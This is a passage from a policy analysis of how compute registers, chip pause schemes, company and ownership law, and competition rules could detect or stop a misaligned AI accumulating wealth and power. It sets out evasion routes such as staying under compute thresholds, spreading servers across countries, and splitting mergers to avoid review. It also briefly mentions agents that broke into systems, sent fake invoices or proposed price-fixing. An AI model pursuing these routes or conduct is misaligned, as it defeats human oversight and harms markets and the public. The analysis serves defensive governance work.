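The signatures would not refer to any particular device, so the bodies could not let one data centre keep running without letting them all. Buterin likes this because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI disaster and would otherwise exempt themselves. The module could also require a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would make it harder to secretly give them to a favoured user.

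Buterin aims to cut compute by 90 to 99 per cent. He would exempt consumer devices, and he expects the nuisance of having to go online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to them. Random inspections could check that industrial chips have the module.

Requiring all three signatures makes the pause easy to start. If each body had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency, the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. An AI trying to prevent a pause would have to win over all three. But accidental pauses would also be more likely. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidentally missing each weekly signature, the chance of at least one missed signature in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14 per cent. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental shutdowns but would also slow the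 response.

The scheme would also take years to become effective, because existing chips lack the module. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and no existing chips wore out, they would fall to 10 per cent of the total after 3.3 years and to 1 per cent after 6.6. Every major chipmaker, including those in China, would have to take part.

Buterin imagines the bodies acting on warning signs that a very capable AI is about to cause catastrophic damage, but an AI lawfully building up money through a profitable software firm might give none. The bodies would also become less willing to start a pause as people came to depend on AI. Even a successful pause would leave the AI's money untouched, so it could outbid people who needed the chips that still worked.

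### The law in December 2026

The most far-reaching American rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in other countries to get round export restrictions. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that reportedly got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia from an operator that bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

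Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

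The rule reaches through several layers of business:

- It adds together the compute of data centres that share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- Suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' direct and indirect owners, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).
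- Operators may have to ask about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)).
- Compute also counts if someone else uses it to train or supply models for a restricted company (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

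Officials have already designed a check that traces compute through middlemen to the company that benefits. But the check stops at that company's headquarters, and its result doesn't depend on who or what runs the company.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls, and that it had backed a bill to change the law. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* (2026)).

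The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act is fairly mild. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee approved in March, by 42 votes to 0, did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce Department could waive parts of it. The act covers chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to servers in American data centres.

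The 2024 plan for cloud customer checks has made less progress. AGORA's tracker entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it in March 2025 as proposed but not enacted. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a softer bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The government has dropped most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights.

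European Union rules cover large AI models and data centres more than the customers who rent computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Separate energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. That is roughly 400 H100 chips and their servers, so the reports could help officials find large sites, but they do not list customers.

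China has gone further on identity. Since 2017 its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and messaging, and the large Chinese cloud companies also ask customers to register under their real names. These rules help the state trace people, but they do not measure how much compute an AI directs. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia has announced something closer to a chip register, under which data centres would disclose their chip imports and power use.

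| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | In force; public comments due by 19 January 2027 | Large amounts of compute for companies from China and other listed countries |
| US Chip Security Act | Part of the planned defence bill, not yet law | Location of exported AI chips |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House only | Clear legal power over cloud access |
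| US cloud customer checks of 2024 | Proposal | Identity of foreign cloud customers |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly dropped | Worldwide chip exports and some model weights |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of very large models |
| EU energy reporting | In force | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more |
| Chinese real-name rules | In force | Identity of people using network services |
| Malaysian disclosure | Announced | Chip imports and power use |
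| Buterin's soft pause | An idea, not law anywhere | All new industrial AI chips |

### What $1 million and $100 million buy

Renting one chip around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours. If the price is p dollars an hour, a budget of M dollars buys

N = M / (8,760 × p)

chip-years. Prices vary with the seller, the type of chip and the length of the contract. The table assumes three plausible prices for an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

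| Assumed price per hour | Cost of a chip-year | $1 million buys | $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $17,520 | 57 chip-years | 5,700 chip-years |
| $3 | $26,280 | 38 chip-years | 3,800 chip-years |
| $5 | $43,800 | 23 chip-years | 2,300 chip-years |

INF Tech's contract is a rough check on these prices. Telepolis reports that it was worth up to $100 million for about 2,300 chips, or $43,500 each. That is $5 per chip per hour if the contract ran for one year and $1.65 if it ran for three, though those chips are much faster than the H100.

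The American remote-access rule applies at 750 chips rented for a year, which costs $19.7 million at $3 per chip-hour. A business with $1 million could rent about a twentieth of that threshold, and one with $100 million could rent five times the threshold. Reaching the European training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations costs a similar amount. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 1.3 × 10²² calculations in a year, so 10²⁵ calculations take about 800 chip-years, or $21 million.

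If the example firm doubled its $100,000 every year and spent all of it on compute, it would reach 750 chips after about seven and a half years. With tenfold annual growth, it would take a little over two years. Even then, neither threshold would apply unless the firm had a parent in a listed country or trained a large model. The other schemes do not depend on the tenant's size. The Chip Security Act covers every exported chip but checks where it is, not who rents it. The 2024 proposal would have required identification of every foreign customer, but reports only on training.

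### Why a size threshold is easy to stay under

Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together. Running the finished model takes far fewer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold the whole model. With $1 million, the example firm could keep four such servers running for a year, each in a different country. They could serve different customers without exchanging any data, so the rule on linked data centres would not add them together.

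A few chips can also do a lot of work. MiniMax said one of its models costs $1 an hour to run. At that rate, $1 million pays for 114 agents running continuously for a year, and $100 million for more than 11,000.

The amount of work per dollar is also rising quickly. Buterin uses this to criticise SB-1047, a failed Californian bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also notes that newer models shift spending from training to use. If the whole 97 per cent fall in the price of AI output since 2024 had come from getting more out of each chip, 750 chips would now do what 25,000 did then. Part of the fall probably came from better chips and thinner margins, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. To keep pace with such a fall, a regulator would have to cut a threshold of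 750 chips to about 23 within two years, which is an ordinary number of chips for a university department or a small startup.

Or the firm might rent no chips and instead pay a developer such as Anthropic for each answer its model gives. A register would then list the developer and its cloud company, but not the firm. As Jones Day reads the remote-access rule, it already counts compute used to supply models to restricted companies. To close this gap, a register could similarly require developers to report their largest customers.

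An AI that wants to build a better successor has to train it, which takes many chips in one place. An AI that only rents existing models depends on what others release. If customers keep moving to the newest models, as Anthropic's sales suggest, this dependence would be a serious handicap in the AI business, though perhaps not in invoicing software. Registers are therefore more useful for finding an AI that develops other AI systems than one that runs an ordinary business.

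### The example firm in the register

At $3 an hour, the example firm's $400,000 a month rents about 183 chips, of which its customers need $20,000 worth, or about 9 chips. A register that started at 750 chips would omit the firm, but one that started at 100 would list the firm, its founder, the data centre's address and the number of chips, and would show how fast that number had grown. An official who compared the entry with the firm's tax return could see that it was renting far more compute than its sales would explain.

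But the official would not know what the other 174 chips were doing, and the cloud company might not either, since a trusted execution environment can hide a tenant's work from it. Many startups also rent far more chips than their current customers need because they are developing a new product. The 200 companies from the banking example would be even harder to find. If each spent $1 million a year, they would rent about 7,600 chips in total, but only about 38 each.

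A register would be more useful for stopping an AI than for discovering one. A court that ordered a shutdown would know which sites to contact. Without a register, officials might have to search the firm's payments for server bills, and they could miss chips that the firm had bought outright years earlier.

A legislature could also require each large tenant to name a person who can end its work, and require cloud companies to test this once a year. In the example firm, the founder would give the order herself, without going through the firm's software, and the cloud company would check that every registered server had stopped. She would pass because she has the login, even if she never meant to use it on her own initiative. A founder who had lost the passwords to her AI would fail because the servers would keep running.

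## Setting ownership rules: AI-run companies, legal personhood and registers of owners

An annual shutdown test needs a person who can give the order, and under property law there usually is one. If a woman owns a shop, a court can order her to pay a debt, seize the shop if she refuses and, in serious cases, send her to prison. If a company owns the shop, the court can fine the company or close it. The court cannot imprison a company, but it can jail a director who defies its orders, and prosecutors can charge the people who committed crimes in the company's name. The law therefore relies on there being a person behind the property whom the threat of prison can deter.

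Contracts made by software cause fairly little trouble. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it. Rules that depend on knowledge or intent are harder to apply. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whether a trader had knowingly exploited a mistake when its program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he was unaware of any mistake. That test makes sense for a program with fixed rules, but nobody can know in advance what a modern AI model will decide over several years of trading.

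Directors also have a duty of care. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The founder of the example firm approves proposals in seconds, but directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and she is the only shareholder. As long as the firm pays its debts, nobody has both the right and a reason to sue her.

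### Whether software can already control a company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already lets software control a company with no human behind it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement:

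1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She resigns, and the company carries on with no members.

The program would not be a legal person, but it would control one, so it could own property and make contracts through the company.

The third step is doubtful because many LLC laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thought that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. He also suggested setting up two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept the result. Bayern defended his reading in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The argument has remained largely theoretical.

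Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not form an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. The example firm avoids this problem because its founder did the paperwork herself.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and thought it made AI much more dangerous. He expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish helps most. He also thought a program could use a company's identity to trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was software. Governments that register companies mostly don't know who controls them, so they could not identify the ones run by software. If one government banned such companies, they could move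 their registration to another that wanted the fees.

LoPucki's prediction about crime looks weaker than his point about identity. Neither the agents that broke into Hugging Face nor those that sent fake invoices in the Bottleneck Labs test needed a company. An AI that wants to lease an office, employ people and sue a customer who won't pay does need one, so his argument applies better to the lawful route than to the criminals he had in mind.

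There is also good evidence that governments compete for registrations. Delaware collects nearly $2 billion a year in company fees, about a third of its budget, according to RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA*. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that the investor Mark Cuban has urged governors to let anyone incorporate using an AI agent and stablecoins, because "First to market makes a killing". In 2026 two governments proposed types of company for AI.

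### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentine law requires a company's shareholders to be humans, or organisations that humans represent, according to El Cronista. In May 2026 President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. He and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, described its new category, the "non-human corporation", in a *Financial Times* article on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), AI agents or robots would operate such a company, and it could have human shareholders but would not need any.

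Milei's main argument is about limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but no more. He thinks nobody will deploy AI that uses its own judgement in unpredictable conditions if they are personally liable for whatever it does. He cites Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, a 2023 case about a group that ran its business through software on a blockchain. An American court found that the group could count as a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for the debts. He also compares his reform with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with limited liability. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands in 1621.

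Milei's summary settles whether the company needs a human shareholder, but not whether it needs a human administrator, the officer who represents an Argentine company and signs for it. A bill could remove the requirement for a human shareholder but still require a human administrator. A court would then have someone to summon, though she might have as little real power as the example firm's founder.

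Milei also wants companies to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners. This would work for a company with human shareholders somewhere up the chain, but a company without any would have nobody to disclose. Unless the law barred such companies from registering, the register would lack a name in the cases where a monitor most needed one.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari had pointed out at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that some countries already treat companies, rivers or gods as legal persons, but that humans make the decisions for all of these, whereas an AI could make its own. He urged political leaders to decide soon whether to recognise AI systems as legal persons, before others decided for them. Milei's answer, at least for companies, is yes. He argues that limited liability would attract investment, but this doesn't address Harari's worry about who makes the decisions.

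In June the bill was still a draft before the Senate. Milei combined it with promises of unregulated AI and low taxes, so other countries would probably have to decide for themselves how to treat an Argentine company that no human owned.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is much more cautious. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced it in *Fortune* in July, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which makes AI for legal work, and co-wrote a 2023 article in *Science* arguing that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI from running a company. The new entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials may exempt participants from some rules.

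The text is in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June. To see what it would require, suppose the founder of the example firm applies:

1. Only organisations registered in Delaware may apply, so she forms a holding company. It would be the AIC's single member, or owner.
2. She describes the risks and her plan for closing the business, and swears that the holding company has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the AI.
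3. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, normally decides within 30 days.
4. The holding company puts in cash. The AIC's assets must always exceed its debts by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or very safe securities.
5. The AI becomes the manager and records every action it takes. Before dealing with customers, the AIC must tell them that it is part of a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where to complain.
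6. The test ends within 24 months. The sandbox closes after 30 months, and the law itself expires after 36 unless the legislature extends it.

The AIC could sell only to organisations, because the draft limits tests to "counterparties" and its definition of that term excludes individuals. The example firm could still sell its invoicing program to companies, but not to a plumber who had not set up a company. The draft also excludes banking.

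Under one rule that deals with the problem in the Singapore case, the law would presume that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent knew anything it could work out from its training. A customer whom the AI had misled would then not have to prove what a programmer was thinking.

The owner's protection is the most disputed part. Under ordinary agency law, a person who uses an agent to do a job can be liable for what the agent does. The draft removes that liability if the AIC had enough capital when the harm happened. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention two exceptions, for failing to provide the capital and for using the company to commit fraud or a willful violation of law. The Delaware General Assembly draft has a third, for letting the AIC do business outside its stated purpose when the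 owner knew or should have known. The draft's definition of a willful violation also covers people who only should have known that the conduct was illegal, which is broader than the word "willful" suggests.

The draft would not help much against an owner who signs everything, because it expects the AI to run the business and does not require the owner to review its decisions. The owner would owe the AIC a duty of care, but only she could sue in its name, so enforcing that duty would mean suing herself. Creditors and officials could act if the company ran short of capital, broke the law or strayed from its purpose, but the example firm would do none of these things.

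Officials would still have one power that could reach it. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend an AIC's owner from the trial and order the company dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe the owner was acting in a way "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The owner could appeal to the committee but could not use the usual court procedure for challenging administrative decisions. A secretary who feared that an AIC was buying far more compute than it needed could argue that the purchases met this standard, without proving a crime.

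But that power applies only to companies that volunteer for the trial. The example firm can already operate as an ordinary LLC, and an AI that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to keep it as one. The trial mainly attracts owners who want liability protection. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a legal status like this, AI businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. This is plausible for businesses that want legal certainty, but much less so for an ownerless AI, which could not name an owner or swear that anyone could switch it off.

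### The dispute over the Delaware draft

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware Governor Matt Meyer for all the state's documents on the project by 9 November. Comer wrote that the proposal could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). He also suspected that unnamed interests were using the state to write rules that would shut out competitors. Meyer noted that the letter came just before an election and said he would wait for the "political winds" to die down.

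The second complaint has some basis. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the plan's two public authors are the official who would run the trial and the founder of the company building it. Delaware paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill. The firm replied that practising lawyers have always helped to write the state's company law. The Secretary of State would also chair the committee and appoint two of its voting members.

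Law professors have concentrated on liability. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield" with no good policy reason. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea a solution in search of a problem. Frank Burns, a Democrat in the state legislature, thinks the protection would encourage people to use riskier models. He also says most of the drafting happened before this year's security breaches became public.

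Supporters told Spotlight Delaware that a trial would let the state see how autonomous AI businesses operate. That is a fair argument, since there is very little evidence about AI-run companies and the draft would require participants to keep records for at least two years after the test. But most of those records would be confidential, and a firm that knew it was in a two-year trial might behave better than it would afterwards.

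The plan was still a proposal on 19 November, according to Quinn (2026), *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it needs three-fifths of each house because it would impose a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC. Comer's investigation may not last that long. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* refers to an incoming Democratic Congress, so he will presumably lose the chairmanship in January. But Burns's concerns show that opposition to the plan isn't confined to Republicans.

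### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other American states have instead moved to deny AI legal personhood. In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants and objects in space. These laws were partly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals.

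House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Whatever an AI earned would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it. Company law already imposes some of these limits. Delaware, for example, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person.

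None of these measures would affect the example firm, because the LLC is the legal person and the founder is its owner and named manager. Ohio's bill would support her claim that everything the AI earns belongs to her, but that is already true in law and makes little difference to who decides how to spend the money.

A ban on ownership would do more against an AI with no founder. Such an AI could not lawfully own anything or sign in its own name, so it would have to pay someone to pose as the owner, which defences against deception might detect. A simple ban, though, would leave it unclear who owns the money the AI has already earned. If the AI cannot legally own its wallet and the law doesn't assign the wallet to anyone else, the AI still controls the tokens because it has the key.

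LoPucki's point about companies that move also applies to state bans. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, and an AIC would be a company managed by an AI, not an AI with personhood. Utah might therefore have to accept a Delaware AIC despite its own law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has suggested making a ban global. This would stop companies from moving to places with looser rules, but Argentina would have to agree, and its president is trying to attract them.

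### Who owns an AI without an owner

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes a way to fill the gap that the bans leave. His starting example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner were lost, the newsletter would keep running, but the tax office would have nobody to bill. Some owners might lose the record on purpose. An untaxed service could undercut taxed competitors and gradually replace them, even if it was no better.

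The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that if an AI agent creates another agent without instructions to do so, nobody owns the new one. People could then program an AI to serve them, give up ownership and enjoy its work tax-free. Fagan thinks old property law rules can prevent this.

The rule of accession gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, so the owner of a cow owns her calf. Fagan would apply this rule where someone can trace an AI to its creator, or where the AI runs on a server that only one person or organisation uses. The creator of an automaton would then generally own its child agents too. That gives victims someone to sue and gives the creator a reason to watch the agents.

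The rule of first possession gives an unowned thing, such as a wild fish, to whoever takes control of it first. Fagan would apply this rule when an AI runs on a large cloud provider's computers and nobody can trace its owner. The first person to gain decrypted access and take custody would own the AI and owe tax on its income.

Some systems would cost more to catch than they are worth. For these he proposes bounties, paid by governments or charities. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the captured system and its money are worth V to the hunter. With a bounty B, the attempt pays on average only if

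B > c/p − V

If an attempt costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in ten, and the system is worth $200,000, the bounty has to exceed $800,000 for hunters to profit on average. A rich AI would need no bounty, because its wealth would attract hunters.

The scheme has some weaknesses. A hunter might break into a system that did have an owner, so someone would first have to rule that it was ownerless. A cheat could release an AI, pretend to find it and collect the bounty. An agent whose wallet key sits in a trusted execution environment might be impossible to capture, although the cloud company could still turn off the server.

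Fagan is mainly concerned with tax and with putting idle systems back to work. This focus matters when the AI is misaligned, because first possession rewards people for catching an AI and keeping it running. The new owner would have a profitable business and little understanding of it, much like the example firm's founder. An AI might even make itself easy to capture by someone likely to approve whatever it proposed. A government worried about takeover would do better to pay hunters for a verified shutdown and take the assets itself, though it would then need to offer larger bounties.

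### Registers of beneficial owners

All these rules work better if officials know which companies lack a real owner. Registers of beneficial owners are the obvious place to look.

The United States created such a register and then exempted most companies from it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have made about 32 million companies report anyone who owned at least 25 per cent or had substantial control. The reports were to go to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, not the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so that only foreign companies registered to do business there had to report. The original law would have covered the example firm even after it grew rich, because the law's exemption for large companies applied only to those with more than 20 full-time employees in the country, but an American firm like it is now exempt.

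European Union countries have kept their registers but restricted who can see them. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened the registers to everyone, because the rule interfered too much with privacy. Under a 2024 directive, authorities have full access, and journalists and campaign groups that investigate money laundering can apply for access. Member states had until July 2026 to pass the access rules. From July 2027 a common regulation will generally count anyone with 25 per cent or more of a company as an owner.

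Both systems record only human beings. In an EU register, the example firm's entry would correctly show its founder as owning 100 per cent, and the 200 companies from the banking example would still look unrelated. If a company has no identifiable owner, the usual fallback is to name a senior manager, which does not work if the manager is software.

Delaware's draft would improve on this only a little. An AIC's public certificate would name its member, but the member could be another Delaware company, and the certificate may not include anything beyond a short list of facts. The public would see the name of the founder's holding company but not necessarily her own. The draft also forbids one AIC from being the member of another, but an ordinary LLC owned by an AIC would seem to qualify, so the committee would have to notice the arrangement and refuse it.

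A register could instead record who can end the AI's access and withdraw the money, and when they last tested this. Delaware's sworn statement about the ability to terminate the AI is close to the first part. Extending it to every company that lets an AI make most of its decisions would take honest owners about an hour a year, though the founder would pass this test as easily as she would pass the cloud company's.

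| Rule | The example firm, whose founder signs everything | An AI with no founder |
|---|---|---|
| Existing company law | Treats it as an ordinary business | Probably dissolves the company after about 90 days without a member |
| Argentina's bill, as Milei describes it | Lists the founder as beneficial owner | May let it register with no human shareholder |
| Delaware's draft | Lets it apply, but it has little reason to | Excludes it |
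| State bans on AI personhood | Change nothing | Deny it property, without always saying who gets it |
| Accession | Confirms that the founder owns the AI's output | Assigns it to its creator, if anyone can trace one |
| First possession and bounties | Do not apply | Give it to whoever captures it |
| Registers of owners | Record the founder correctly, where companies must report | Show a blank or a false name |

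### Whether recognition makes an AI easier to punish

The case for recognition is that a court needs something to act against. If an AI trades through a company, a customer can sue the company, and a judge can seize its bank balance or appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes over the assets. A receiver can stop the AI when the founder of the example firm in practice cannot, because the receiver does not depend on the AI's reports to decide whether to stop it. Delaware's draft would make this easier by requiring an AIC to hold some of its reserves where a court can reach them. Its definition of cash covers money and bank balances, but probably not stablecoins.

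However, courts can already do nearly all of this to an ordinary company. Recognition would help most against AIs that have no company or owner, but Delaware's version excludes them because it dissolves any AIC that loses its member.

Dissolving a company does not remove the AI that ran it, either. After paying its debts, a dissolved AIC would hand its remaining assets to its member. If the founder then approved the AI's next proposal, the money could go straight into a new company with the same manager. The draft sets no limit on how many AICs one AI may manage, so an AI with 200 of them could lose one and carry on. For the penalty to work, a court would have to bar the AI from managing other companies, a ban that human directors already face in many countries. Because an AI, unlike a human director, can be copied, the court would also need a way to recognise the same model under another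 name.

Whether legal recognition makes an AI richer depends on whether a human remains entitled to the profits. An AIC's owner may withdraw money whenever enough capital is left, and under the draft the AI cannot forbid it. Regular withdrawals would sharply slow the company's growth. A non-human corporation with no shareholders would have nobody entitled to its profits, so it could lawfully reinvest them all indefinitely, without interruption from inheritance, divorce or an owner's change of mind.

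Salib and Goldstein would accept that kind of wealth to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. A legislature that accepted the bargain could still copy Delaware's expiry date, so that the right to own property lapsed unless politicians voted to renew it. The right could then end without a frightening event to prompt a repeal. The expiry date would work better if AI-run companies were still small at the time of the vote, because their employees, customers and suppliers would all have reasons to ask for an extension.

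## Applying competition law to growth directed by AI

Competition law is the body of law that governments already use against companies that have grown too powerful. It has three main branches:

- Agreements: rivals may not agree on prices, share out customers or rig bids. In the United States this rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, and in the European Union it is Article 101 of the treaty on how the Union works.
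- Dominance: a company with great power over a market may not protect or extend it by unfair means, such as paying customers to refuse a rival's product. Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the EU treaty cover this.
- Mergers: an authority can go to court to stop a purchase that would seriously weaken competition, or in the EU can block it directly.

Neither US nor EU competition law forbids a company to become large by selling something people want. In Grinnell (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolies from those that result from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In Trinko (2004), it called the lawful charging of monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", because the hope of earning them encourages companies to take risks. The EU's highest court ruled in Michelin (1983) that dominance is not wrong in itself,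 but gives a company a "special responsibility" not to damage competition. In Post Danmark (2012), it accepted that fair competition may drive less efficient rivals out of business. EU law is somewhat stricter than US law, since it also forbids dominant companies to charge unfairly high prices. But Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a misaligned AI eliminates its rivals by selling better products, is broadly lawful in both the US and the EU.

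### The example firm as it grows

Suppose small businesses spend $2 billion a year on invoicing software. With 100,000 customers paying $30 a month, the example firm sells $36 million a year and has 1.8 per cent of the market. If its sales double every year, it will have half the market in just under five years.

| Yearly sales | Market share | What an authority could act on |
|---|---|---|
| $36 million | 1.8% | An agreement with a rival |
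| $200 million | 10% | Also a purchase that would harm competition |
| $1 billion | 50% | Also abuse of dominance in the EU |
| $1.4 billion | 70% | Also unlawful monopolisation in the United States |

The rule on agreements applies to even the smallest company. If the firm's AI emailed a competitor to suggest that both charge $35, and the competitor accepted, prosecutors could act at once. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that American law treats price-fixing as illegal whatever the reason. Agents in the Vending-Bench tests proposed such agreements, so this is a plausible first offence.

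An honest AI running a company would probably first deal with a competition authority when the company bought another. American buyers generally have to report purchases above roughly $130 million and wait 30 days. Officials could then ask for the firm's internal documents and might learn how few of its decisions the founder makes. Authorities can also challenge smaller purchases, but they often don't hear about them. The firm can avoid this review by growing without buying other companies.

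EU courts presume that a company with half a market is dominant. American courts usually require a larger share. In a 1945 judgment against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought 90 per cent was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent doubtful and 33 per cent too little. Even if a firm held 70 per cent, a competition authority would have to prove that it had also done something wrong. A court that found a violation could in theory split the firm in two, but if both halves kept the same AI, one decision-maker would still run both.

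### Small in every market

Competition authorities define a market by asking what customers could switch to. They therefore treat invoicing software and office cleaning as separate markets and do not add together an AI's shares in the two.

Suppose an AI directs companies that have 5 per cent of each of 400 markets, and each market is worth $500 million a year. Its sales are $10 billion, but it leads nowhere. American officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares. If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

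(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the American agencies presume harm if a merger takes the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. In each market, the AI could buy a second company with a 5 per cent share, which would add 50 points, and then a third, which would add exactly 100. This would triple its sales to $30 billion without triggering the presumption. However, the same guidelines allow officials to examine a series of purchases as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach in 2023, when it sued a company that had bought up anaesthesia practices across Texas, but all those purchases were in one line of business.

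Companies that spread across many markets in this way may become more common. Hadfield and Koh point out that many limits on company size are human, such as slow communication and employees who avoid work. In one model they describe, as AI makes it cheaper to run different businesses together, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. They caution that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. This is a good reason not to expect higher prices in the 400 markets. But an AI could still use $30 billion of sales to buy compute, employ people in every region and lobby on many subjects at once.

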